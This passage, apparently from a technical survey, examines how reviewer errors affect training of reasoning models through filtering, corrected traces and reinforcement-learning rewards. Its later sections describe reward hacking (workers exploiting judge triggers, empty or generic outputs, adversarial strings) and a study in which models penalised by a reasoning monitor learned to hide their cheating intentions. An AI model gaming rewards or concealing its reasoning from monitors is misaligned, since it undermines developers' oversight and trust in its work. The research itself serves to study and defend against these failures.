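The worker's size also seems to matter. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that pushback turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right in the smallest models, and that the two effects were about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some newer models are firmer still. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 seldom dropped a right answer when someone merely questioned it.

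A model under pressure can also change its answer without changing its reasoning. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes cases in which the written reasoning still reached the right answer, but the model then gave a different one. A developer can catch these cases without an answer key by comparing the end of the reasoning with the stated answer.

### Filtering instead of repairing

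When a developer uses the reviewer only as a filter, review errors affect which traces remain. The filter keeps $A(1-q)$ of the traces as right ones and $(1-A)(1-r)$ as wrong ones, so the share of the kept set that is right is

$$K = \frac{A(1-q)}{A(1-q)+(1-A)(1-r)}.$$

Gupta and Joshi cite a fairly weak filter, a language model that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones on MATH-500. The table applies these rates to 1,000 traces from a good worker and from a poor one.

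| Right before filtering | Right traces kept | Wrong traces kept | Share of the kept set that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 670 | 67 | 91% |
| 30% | 251 | 235 | 52% |

The filter keeps right traces about 2.5 times as often as wrong ones, so it multiplies the ratio of right to wrong traces by about 2.5. A starting ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 10 to 1, which means about 9% of the kept traces are wrong. When the ratio starts at 3 to 7, it ends only slightly better than even, and almost half of the kept traces are wrong.

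This calculation also assumes fixed rates, so its result for the poor worker is probably too favourable. If only 30% of the traces are right, the problems are likely to be hard for the reviewer too. On the hardest quarter of problems, the reviewers that Zhou and colleagues tested rejected 49.0% of the correct solutions. With that rate and the same false-acceptance rate, the kept set would be 39% right. Filtering can also do little for a strong worker. One reviewer in the same experiments rejected 17% of a strong worker's wrong answers. Combined with the 16.2% false-alarm rate, this would leave the kept set 80.2% right, compared with 80% before filtering.

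A second filter would multiply the ratio of right to wrong answers by 2.5 again if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The set that started 30% right would then be about 73% right after both filters. Reviewers share many of their mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

The jury was a much better filter on the AIME traces. Of the 1,043 traces it left unflagged, 1,031 (98.8%) had the right answer. Repairing the flagged traces instead of discarding them raised the number of right answers to 1,699, but only 88.5% of the whole set was right. A developer could start with the unflagged traces and add the retried ones, but the retried ones would need another review first because they include 209 wrong answers alongside 668 right ones.

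## Training on reviewed traces

By the calculation above, even a weak filter can raise the share of right answers in a training set from 80% to 91%. This does not guarantee a better student, because the filter also makes the set smaller and changes the mix of problems, and a student may learn something useful from a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

### Does dropping wrong answers help?

*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments for OpenThoughts, a project that builds open training sets for reasoning models. The team's first large set contained 114,000 problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1. The team dropped mathematics, code and puzzle traces that failed an answer check, and later trained student models with and without this filter.

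The team used a more controlled design for a newer set. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 63,200 answers to mathematics problems, and the team took 31,600 of them after applying each filter. One filter used a GPT model to verify the answers, and the baseline picked answers at random. A separate experiment compared a random sample of 16,000 code examples with 16,000 examples in which every Python program had to pass a test written by GPT-4o-mini.

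| Training set and test | Student's parameters | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, average over all subjects | 7 billion | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Original set, average over all subjects | 32 billion | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Newer mathematics set, average over all subjects | 7 billion | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Code set, LiveCodeBench | 7 billion | 36.0 | 38.5 |

On the original set, the filter hurt the small student and helped the large one. Guha and colleagues say only that verification *may* have these effects. Some caution is sensible because they don't report the size of the unfiltered version, and their margins of error come from testing the same student several times, not from repeating the training.

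In the newer experiments, no filter clearly beat training on all 63,200 answers, so the team stopped filtering answers. Its final model was trained on 1.2 million unfiltered examples and solved 53% of AIME 2025, compared with 38% for a DeepSeek student of the same size. So a student can do well without an answer filter, although a better filter might still have helped.

Some of the filters probably threw away correct traces. When the team filtered the original set with a rule-based answer checker instead of a language model, only 83,000 traces remained, and the student scored 82.2 on MATH-500 instead of 89.0. Such a program has trouble finding an answer inside a complicated expression, so some of the rejected traces were probably correct, though the smaller set could also explain the lower score. The 82.2 depends on the program used to read the student's answers, because the same student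 scored only 55.0 when the team used a different one.

### What else the filter removes

Wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, so removing traces with wrong answers also makes the training set easier. Suppose a developer has 500 traces for easy problems, 90% of them right, and 500 for hard problems, 20% of them right. A perfect answer check keeps 450 easy traces and 100 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from 50% to 18%. Using equal numbers of traces in the comparison does not restore the original share.

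This matters because hard problems seem to make better training data. Guha and colleagues improved average scores by 4% to 6% when they chose problems that a model rated as difficult or answered at length, instead of choosing at random.

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking result in favour of keeping traces with wrong answers. Fan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to reason more briefly, using 1,000 of its own traces, many of them shortened. Only 421 had the right answer. The model scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 when trained on all 1,000 traces and 43.3% when trained on only those 421. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%. Fan and colleagues conclude that traces with wrong answers still teach a model how to break down a problem, check its work and correct itself.

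The experiment can't establish this, because the two sets differed in size and difficulty as well as correctness. Fan and colleagues found that their filter mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems. Training on a random sample of 421 traces would have shown the effect of size, and a sample matched for difficulty was needed to show the effect of correctness. Size alone may not matter much, since a 7-billion-parameter student in the same paper scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 when trained on 200 examples and 52.5% when trained on 1,000.

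The scores are also noisy. Each competition has 30 problems, so the gap on AIME is two problems. The untrained model scored 73.3% on AIME, so training on either set lowered its score. In the paper's main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, what appears to be the same model scores 59.4% on AIME and only 32.7% on HMMT with the full method. That HMMT score is slightly below the 33.3% of the student trained only on correct traces.

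The benefit of removing wrong answers is small enough, at least for small student models, that a change in size, difficulty or chance can outweigh it. Neither project shows that wrong answers are good for a student model.

### Students that learn from broken traces

Puduppully and colleagues deliberately damaged traces. They again trained very small models on arithmetic problems that a program can check. For some students, they shuffled the tokens in the first part of each training trace. Other students learned from traces for different problems, or from answers with no trace.

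| Training traces | Accuracy on problems of the length seen in training (up to 15 operations) | Accuracy on longer problems (20 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 83.9% |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 43.5% |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5% | 18.4% |
| No trace | 87.6% | 18.0% |
| Trace from another problem | 81.7% | 16.5% |

Students trained on the most lightly damaged traces answered as well as those trained on valid traces, although none of the traces they wrote passed the program's check. Because the shuffling affected whole sentences, it scrambled about 21% of the tokens. Students trained on more heavily damaged traces still did well on short problems but failed on longer ones. Students trained on traces from other problems did slightly worse than those trained without traces.

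A developer who measures only final answers could therefore fail to notice that a student's reasoning has become unreadable. The experiment is weaker evidence about review errors, because none of the damaged sets contained the kind of plausible mistake that a reviewer might wrongly accept. A shuffled passage still contains the right names and numbers, which a student may be able to use. But if a reviewer accepts a clear false statement such as "numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24", a student could learn the false rule.

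Another test shows that students copy the habits in their training traces. Puduppully and colleagues wrote traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, including those the question didn't need, and a student trained on these traces did the same. On problems with 15 operations, only 40.2% of its traces left out all unnecessary calculations, compared with 99.9% for a student trained on minimal traces.

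### Better answers with more errors in the steps

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to the reasoning in a more realistic setting, medical exam questions. They had a DeepSeek teacher write two traces for each of 10,178 questions and kept traces with the right answer. If the teacher could not produce enough of these, they showed it the answer and asked it to reason towards it. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the traces and tested it on 1,273 new questions.

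The student's majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, but its steps contained more factual errors than before. Kimi-K2.6, a separate model, judged each step separately, with instructions to ignore tone and fluency. Two clinical experts also judged 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

| Who judged the steps | Errors before training | Errors after training | Errors in the teacher's steps |
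|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| First expert | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
| Second expert | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

The experts found fewer errors than Kimi did, so the exact rates depend on the judge, but all three found a large increase. In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training, but after training it confused an impaired ability to dilute with the opposite, an impaired ability to concentrate.

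Majority voting partly explains how the answers can improve while the steps get worse. Training turned 159 wrong answers into right ones, and in 123 of these cases the right option had already been the model's second most common answer, so a fairly small shift in votes was enough to change the result. The vote does not depend on whether the medical claims in the trace are true.

An answer filter would not have caught the new errors. On the 784 questions where the audited trace had the right answer both before and after training, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Most of the errors can't be copies of the teacher's mistakes, because the teacher made far fewer. Jiang and colleagues think the student learned to write like an expert without learning all the facts an expert needs.

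The teacher wrote 4.3% of the training traces after seeing the answer, and these traces accounted for roughly a quarter of the student's increase in errors. When the researchers left them out and retrained the student, the average rise in errors on 500 questions fell from 16.0 to 11.8 percentage points. This fits the harm that Lee and colleagues found in mathematics when a model wrote its reasoning towards a known answer.

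The effect was smaller in larger students, although the error rate of a 32-billion-parameter student still rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Mistral-7B, which was much weaker at the start, improved in both accuracy (from 48.6% to 67.6%) and error rate (from 56.5% to 49.1%). On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with short explanations, the error rate did not rise.

A developer who wants right answers should therefore judge a filter differently from one who wants sound reasoning. The evidence that filtering helps models reach right answers is mixed. Checking the answer is clearly not enough to establish that the reasoning is sound, so someone has to review the student's own steps after training. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether removing flawed steps from the teacher's traces would have helped, but doing so could have removed only the teacher's mistakes, which were the smaller part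 of the problem.

### Which part of a corrected trace to learn from

If the developer filters out failed traces, the student learns nothing from the problems the worker failed. Corrected traces can let the student learn from those problems, but the developer has to decide whether it should learn to write the prefix, the correction, the continuation or some combination.

In InT, a model corrected single steps in its own failed traces with access to a reference solution. To test these choices, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the same model in four ways and evaluated each version on 235 problems.

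| What the student learned to write | Problems solved at least once | Correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and correction | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including corrections that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| Correction without the prefix | 162 | 2.87% |
| Prefix, correction and continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

In the best version, if $s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}$ are the sound steps and $c$ is the correction, training raises

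$$\log \pi(c \mid x, s_{1:k-1}) + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \log \pi(s_i \mid x, s_{1:i-1}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the student gives to a step after reading the problem $x$ and the steps before it. The original wrong step does not appear, and nothing after the correction counts.

The prefix matters because a correction only makes sense in its context. A student that reaches the overlap through different steps may make a different mistake, which the correction "multiples of 12" won't fix. Training on the prefix makes the student more likely to reach the point where the correction applies.

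Why the continuation did so much harm is less obvious. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying one successful ending makes the model explore fewer alternatives later, which is bad preparation for reinforcement learning. Length may also matter, because a continuation is usually much longer than a correction and so would take up most of the training. The continuation's steps may also contain errors, since the check covers only its final answer. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

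Filtering helped here, unlike in the OpenThoughts experiments. Training only on corrections that led to at least one right answer in 32 continuations worked better than training on all the corrections. Filtering slightly increased the number of problems solved and increased the share of correct attempts by more.

### How much the corrections add

After this fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues trained the model further with reinforcement learning. Its score on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. But reinforcement learning alone raised the original model's score to 23.5%.

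| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | Average of four test sets | Success on the training problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 32.0% | 13.5% |
| Reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Corrections, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.9% | 28.8% |

(The average leaves out the training problems. On two of the four test sets, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.)

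The corrections therefore added about 2 points on IMO-AnswerBench and 3 on average. Two points is less than one problem out of 40, although the team ran each problem 128 times to reduce noise. The training pool also included problems from the rest of IMO-AnswerBench, so this test set is less independent than the others.

The corrections had a much larger effect on the training problems, where they more than doubled the success rate. At the start of reinforcement learning, the original model failed every attempt on more than 80% of these problems, so it could learn nothing from them. A model that has learned some corrections succeeds occasionally, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes.

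Training on full reference solutions did not have this benefit on new problems. The solutions were correct but very different from what the model would have written. Yang and colleagues found that training on them made the model's choice of words more random, which gave reinforcement learning a worse starting point. A correct trace in an unfamiliar style can be worse training data for a student model than its own trace with one step changed.

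### Traces that keep the mistake

InT removes the wrong step from the training example, so the student trains only on correct steps. But the student will still make mistakes and needs to detect them. Li and Goyal found that students can inherit a teacher's poor recovery from bad text even when every training trace has the right answer. An alternative is to leave the mistake in the trace and show the student how to recover from it.

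There is some evidence that tidying up traces harms the student trained on them. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 traces and used words such as "wait" to find and remove passages in which the model questioned its own work. The student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. But the edit also cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, so it removed far more than the self-corrections. Training only on intact traces below about 2,000 tokens gave a score of 34.2, which suggests that length accounts for much of the loss.

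Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, built training traces with real mistakes and checked corrections. While the worker reasons about a logic problem, a language model translates each step into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. If a step scores too low, the worker goes back and writes it again. The researchers saved about 6,000 of these traces, with both the failed step and its replacement. In the multiples example, the trace would read:

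1. There are 25 multiples of 4.
2. There are 16 multiples of 6.
3. Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 24, so there are 4.
4. A special marker that means "go back".
5. Numbers divisible by both are multiples of 12, so there are 8.
6. 25 + 16 - 8 = 33.

The student learns to produce the marker itself, so it doesn't need the solver when it answers a new question. The table shows average results over eight logic and reasoning benchmarks. In the last two columns, each right answer is weighted by the share of its steps that pass the solver, so it counts as half if half of them pass.

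| Student | Right answers before training | Right answers after | Weighted by verified steps, before | Weighted by verified steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5% | 68.1% | 32.1% | 39.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 63.1% | 31.9% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0% | 71.2% | 35.1% | 38.5% |

All three students gave more right answers. It is less clear whether their steps improved, because a student that gives more right answers also gets a higher weighted score. Dividing the weighted score by the number of right answers gives the approximate share of verified steps behind each right answer. That share rose from about 56% to 58% for Llama and from 51% to 54% for Qwen, but fell from 64% to 55% for Mistral. Most of the gain therefore came from more right answers rather than sounder steps.

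Hu and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on data without the backtracking, and this control gives better evidence for keeping the mistakes. On every benchmark, the student trained on mistakes and corrections wrote a larger share of verifiable steps. The same solver setup selected the training traces and graded these steps, so the student may partly have learned to write in a form that is easy to translate into logic.

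LogicTrack's training formula counts every step, including the mistake, so the student learns to write "multiples of 24" as well as to retract it. A developer could leave the wrong step in the text but exclude it from the loss, so that the student would learn what to do after the mistake without learning to make it.

A false alarm damages these traces in a different way. If the reviewer rejects the correct count of 16 multiples of 6, the trace shows the student writing a correct step, then going back and replacing it. A student trained on many such examples might learn to abandon its own correct work.

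### Correcting the probabilities instead of the text

All the methods so far give the student a text to copy. Shen and colleagues instead leave the student's own failed trace unchanged and correct the probabilities it gives to each next token. The teacher is a frozen copy of the student's starting model, and it knows more because it also reads the reviewer's notes. At each position $t$ in the trace, the student has a probability distribution $p_t$ over the next token and the teacher has another, $q_t$. The basic loss is

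$$d_t = \sum_v q_t(v)\,\log\frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every possible token $v$. It is zero when the two distributions agree.

For instance, suppose the student has written "numbers divisible by both are multiples of" and gives "24" a probability of 0.8 and "12" a probability of 0.2. The teacher has read a note saying that 12 is divisible by both, and gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is

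$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.8} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.2} \approx 1.15,$$

and training moves the student's probabilities towards "12". In the sound steps before this point, the teacher and the student mostly agree, so little changes.

An older version of the method showed the teacher the complete reference solution at every position. Shen and colleagues argue that this can disturb steps that were already right. For example, the reference solution to the multiples problem might count in blocks of 12, each containing four suitable numbers. That gives 32 up to 96, and 100 makes 33. A teacher that sees this solution might push the student away from counting the multiples of 4 and 6, even though that approach also works.

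To avoid this, the reviewer writes two notes. For the wrong step, the teacher reads an explanation of the error and the result the student should reach. For the sound steps before it, the teacher reads a short derivation that follows the student's own approach up to the repaired step. The method uses these notes only if the student can continue from the repaired steps to the right answer within a fixed number of rounds. Otherwise, it uses the full reference solution.

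Shen and colleagues report substantial gains across several datasets and model sizes. *Edit, Don't Imitate* (2026) also uses a teacher's repair to guide word probabilities on the student's own trace.

The reviewer's mistakes affect the student less directly this way, because the student never copies the reviewer's words, but they still have an effect. If the reviewer wrongly notes that there are 17 multiples of 6, the teacher will raise the probability of "17" at that point. The check on the final answer may not catch this, because it tests the repaired step and its continuation, not the notes the teacher reads. The fallback is also most likely to apply to the hardest problems, where the teacher has the most reason to copy from the reference solution without deriving anything.

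### Learning the correction without learning to recover

*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports that student models learned to predict verified corrections but recovered from errors no better than before.

This warning matters because the loss in all of these methods measures prediction. In training, a reviewer always chooses where the correction comes, but a student working alone has to detect the mistake, decide to go back and find the right replacement. Better prediction may help only with finding the replacement.

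Yang and colleagues show that InT raised the probability of correction text even on problems the student had not seen, but this alone doesn't show that the student could avoid or repair a mistake. The student also solved more problems after training, which is stronger evidence, though it doesn't show whether the student made fewer mistakes or recovered from more of them. LogicTrack's students learned an explicit way to go back, but Hu and colleagues measured answers and verified steps, not how often a student recovered from a given error.

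A recovery test like Li and Goyal's would settle this. The developer would insert the same wrong step into each student's reasoning and compare how often the students reach the right answer with valid steps. The model that Kim and colleagues trained on its own failed prefixes recovered more often, perhaps because it had to correct each error itself.

### How far the reviewer's mistakes reach the student

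These results suggest that the type of mistake a reviewer makes could matter more than the number. A modest share of wrong answers did little measurable harm to small students, but patterns in the training traces had much clearer effects. Puduppully and colleagues' student copied the habit of calculating unnecessary quantities, and in the medical experiment one group of traces, 4.3% of the set, caused about a quarter of the rise in errors.

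Reviewers tend to overlook missing premises, and copies of one model tend to miss the same steps. A reviewer that misses 5% of errors at random might do less harm than one that misses 2%, all of the same kind. If the second reviewer always passes proofs with a missing case, for example, the student model will train on many examples with that gap and few that mark it as a mistake. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which tested it.

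Mistakes in corrections are probably more dangerous than mistakes in filtering, because the student learns to write the reviewer's words. In InT's best version, each example ends with the correction, so there is no later text in which to retract a false claim. The answer check offers limited protection because it keeps a correction if at least one of 32 continuations succeeds. A false remark can therefore survive unless the worker fails all 32 times.

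A developer who finds errors in a student's reasoning also can't assume that the reviewer missed similar errors in the training traces. In the medical experiment, the student made far more mistakes than its teacher, so it would probably still have made many of them after a perfect review of those traces.

None of these studies varied only the reviewer's error rate. To test its effect directly, researchers could keep the problems and the number of traces fixed and plant plausible wrong steps in, say, 0%, 2% and 10% of the traces. They would then train a student on each version and measure how often it gives right answers and valid steps on new problems. They could also compare scattered errors with the same number of errors of a single kind. Puduppully and colleagues' arithmetic problems would suit this well because a program can check every step, although models as small as the ones in that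 study may not behave like larger ones.

A second test would use real reviewers. One student would train on traces selected by a model, another on traces selected by experts, and a third on a random sample. Each set would have the same number of traces and the same mix of difficulty. Without such comparisons, a developer can measure how many errors a reviewer misses but can't predict how much worse those errors will make the student.

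## When the reviewer's verdict becomes a reward

When a developer filters or repairs a set of traces, the reviewer judges text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, the worker writes several traces for each problem, the reviewer scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The worker then writes new traces, and the cycle repeats hundreds of times. If the reviewer wrongly accepts a certain kind of trace, the worker can learn to write more of that kind.

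### Random mistakes weaken the signal

Let $\alpha$ be the reviewer's false acceptance rate (out of all wrong traces) and $\beta$ its false-alarm rate (out of all right ones). An accepted trace earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. On average, a right trace then earns $1-\beta$ and a wrong one earns $\alpha$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \alpha - \beta.$$

A perfect reviewer has a $J$ of 1. A reviewer that accepts everything, or decides by tossing a coin, has a $J$ of 0. If $J$ is negative, wrong traces receive more reward than right ones.

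GRPO, a common training method, compares each trace's reward with the average reward for all the worker's traces on the same problem. If the worker solves the problem with probability $p$, that average is $\alpha + Jp$. A correct trace therefore scores $J(1-p)$ above the average, and an incorrect one scores $Jp$ below it. With a perfect reviewer, these gaps would be $1-p$ and $p$, so the reviewer's errors multiply both by $J$.

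The weak filter described earlier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.50. Suppose the worker solves a problem a quarter of the time.

| | Perfect reviewer | Weak filter as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of a right trace | 1 | 0.838 |
| Average reward of a wrong trace | 0 | 0.336 |
| Average over all traces | 0.25 | 0.462 |
| Right trace, compared with the average | +0.75 | +0.377 |
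| Wrong trace, compared with the average | -0.25 | -0.126 |

Training still pushes the worker in the right direction, at about half the strength. (GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which reduces the strength here to about 44%.)

If the same reviewer filtered these traces once, only 45% of the traces it kept would be right. Reinforcement learning can do better because the worker improves, so the next batch contains more right traces. If the reviewer's errors are purely random and $J$ is positive, theory predicts that the worker will do as well as it would with a perfect reviewer, but only if training lasts long enough and includes no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

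Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers 58 studies of reviewer and checker errors, cite an experiment that comes close to this prediction. Researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained on correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ was higher. The type of error also mattered in a programming experiment with a $J$ of 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

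Some models improve even when the reward carries no information. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model's training data may have included many of the test problems. A better benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the worker learned anything from the reviewer, especially since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a model use a Qwen model.

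### Mistakes the worker can learn to trigger

The worker can change $\alpha$, which the formula treats as fixed. Suppose a reviewer is perfect except that it accepts any trace beginning with "Clearly". If one wrong trace in 1,000 begins that way, $\alpha$ is 0.001 and $J$ is 0.999, so the reviewer would look excellent on a fixed test set. If the worker solves a problem a quarter of the time, an ordinary trace earns an average reward of 0.25, and a trace that begins with "Clearly" earns 1. Training therefore makes that opening more common. Once every trace begins with it, $\alpha$ is 1, $J$ is 0, and solving the problem no longer increases the worker's reward.

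Egashira and colleagues planted flaws like this in an answer checker for arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, the worker reached 85.6% accuracy with the correct checker. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The worker did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the trigger added too little reward. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the worker happened to use it at the start.

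The survey's other examples show how much the outcome depends on the kind of error.

| Kind of error | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Random: rewards flipped for 40% of questions | 72.0% accuracy, against 75.9% with correct rewards |
| Wrong answer keys, taken from the model's own mistakes | Average loss of 1.5 points with 10% of keys wrong and 9.8 points with all of them wrong |
| Program tests that pass some wrong code | Reward rose, but accuracy on new problems did not change |
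| A planted trigger, the word "python" | 0.6% accuracy, against 85.6% with a correct checker |
| A language-model judge that accepts generic openings | 94% of the worker's outputs became "Thought Process:" |

The worker found the last flaw during training; nobody had planted it. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the worker learned to submit empty answers.

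Answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers, while language-model judges more often accept wrong ones. This makes a language model a riskier source of reward, though the risk depends on whether the worker can trigger the judge's mistakes. The false acceptance rate can also rise without any trigger, because reviewers miss a larger share of a strong worker's errors.

### Step scorers and fluent text

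Most of these experiments rewarded models for correct final answers or for passing program tests. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score each reasoning step. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems, using one such model's scores as the only reward.

With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the scorer, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never went above 4%. To find out what the worker had learned, the researchers had a model rephrase its traces on AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics.

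| Traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, so 43% of the gain came from wording. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 57% to content, but the content was almost never correct, so this part doesn't reflect better reasoning either. It may come partly from features that survive rephrasing, such as the number of steps or how elaborate they look.

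A test on fixed traces did not reveal this. The researchers had also rephrased traces written before any such training and scored them with a larger Skywork model and with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Rephrasing changed the average score by only 0.01 to 0.02. Ordinary traces may rarely contain the wording that the scorer overrates, but training rewards the model for producing it.

The Qwen scorer failed differently. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score it gave any step as the reward for the whole trace. Within 100 training updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the worker had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so a reviewer that only looks for the first wrong step would have to pass it. This is why Balcan and colleagues require that a right step also make progress towards the answer.

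The same scorer had resisted a direct attack, in which the researchers used its gradients to search for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed traces. They found none that worked reliably. Resistance to this kind of attack therefore doesn't show that a scorer is safe to train against. The attack did work on the small Skywork scorer, where a string raised the average score on unseen problems from 0.305 to 0.924.

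The experiment was also a hard case because the worker was small and could solve almost none of the problems, so it had little chance of earning reward by solving them correctly. A stronger worker on easier problems might learn some mathematics before it found a flaw in the scorer.

### Remedies and how narrowly researchers tested them

One approach is to train the scorer to accept fewer wrong steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, did this with the Qwen scorer. They showed it pairs of possible next steps after the same prefix, $s^+$ right and $s^-$ wrong, and minimised

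$$-\log \sigma\big(r(s^+) - r(s^-)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is large when the wrong step scores as high as the right one. To get more wrong steps without new human labels, they took later steps from the same trace and moved them forward. In the multiples example, "25 + 16 - 8 = 33" straight after step 1 would be such a step, because it is true but comes too early.

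On a test of single steps, the false acceptance rate fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, while false alarms rose from 4.3% to 12.7%, so $J$ rose from about 0.26 to 0.40. A 1.5-billion-parameter worker trained with the new scorer as its reward scored 42.5% on grade-school problems, compared with 31.2% for a worker trained with the old scorer. It did slightly worse on two of the other five tests.

Both scores may be lower than the worker's score before training. Gupta and Joshi list another experiment, apparently by an overlapping team, in which training on a step scorer's rewards lowered a model of the same size from 71.11% to 31.16% on these grade-school problems. The old scorer produced the same 31.16% in the comparison by Agrawal and colleagues. If the two results come from the same run, the new scorer reduced the drop but still left the worker much worse than before training.

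For random errors, a developer can correct the reward itself. If $\tilde r$ is the reviewer's reward, then

$$\frac{\tilde r - \alpha}{J}$$

averages 1 for right traces and 0 for wrong ones. With the weak filter's rates, an accepted trace earns 1.32 and a rejected one -0.67. The smaller $J$ is, the more these values vary. In practice, a related correction that needs only the false-alarm rate raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers had added the errors themselves. With real checkers, corrections of this kind added between 1.2 and 6.7 points. That related correction failed when the answer keys contained the model's own typical mistakes, and nobody has tested either version against errors that the worker can trigger.

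Other remedies target those errors directly:

- Researchers searched for short strings that a judge wrongly accepts, then trained the judge to reject them. The average number of false acceptances in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and the collapses stopped. But a new search found strings that still fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.
- In the arithmetic experiments, alternating with a perfect checker every ten updates turned a stall into a delay. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker every two updates, and even then the worker kept producing the trigger.
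- A team training a mathematics model consulted the step scorer only when all the worker's attempts at a problem had failed. This avoided the exploitation that occurred when the scorer supplied the whole reward.

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against such errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. None of these defences has been shown to work against every kind of error.

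Developers can also retrain the reviewer as the worker changes, as DeepSeek did with its proof verifier. Either way, they should measure both of the reviewer's error rates on the worker's own traces at the start and end of training, and track the worker's accuracy with a separate check that is never used as the reward. In the Skywork experiment, comparing reward with accuracy was enough to reveal the problem.

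### When training teaches a model to hide its reasoning

A reviewer can also look for signs that the worker is cheating or means to cause harm. For *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI on programming tasks that the models could sometimes appear to complete without doing the work. The models often wrote openly that they planned to cheat. GPT-4o, acting as the reviewer, caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the models' actions and outputs.

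The researchers then trained another model with a penalty for reasoning that the reviewer flagged. Early in training, the penalty helped the model do more of the tasks properly. With more training, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning and kept cheating.

A model can avoid such a penalty by behaving well or by writing nothing suspicious, and the reviewer's score is the same either way. If cheating still earns a reward, the model gets more reward by hiding it than by stopping. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training favours whichever traces score highest. The reasoning becomes less monitorable, and the change is hard to notice because harmless-looking reasoning is also what a developer would hope to see.

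Penalising incorrect steps might have a similar effect. A worker could learn to write a tidy argument that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Baker and colleagues did not test this, and the wording that the Skywork scorer rewarded is only indirect evidence for it.

### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Because of this risk, OpenAI and Anthropic try to keep a model's reasoning away from whatever calculates its reward. Both have failed at times. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders (language models that score outputs in reinforcement learning) had been able to read the reasoning of models it later released, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training traces. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to search its past training runs for such mistakes.

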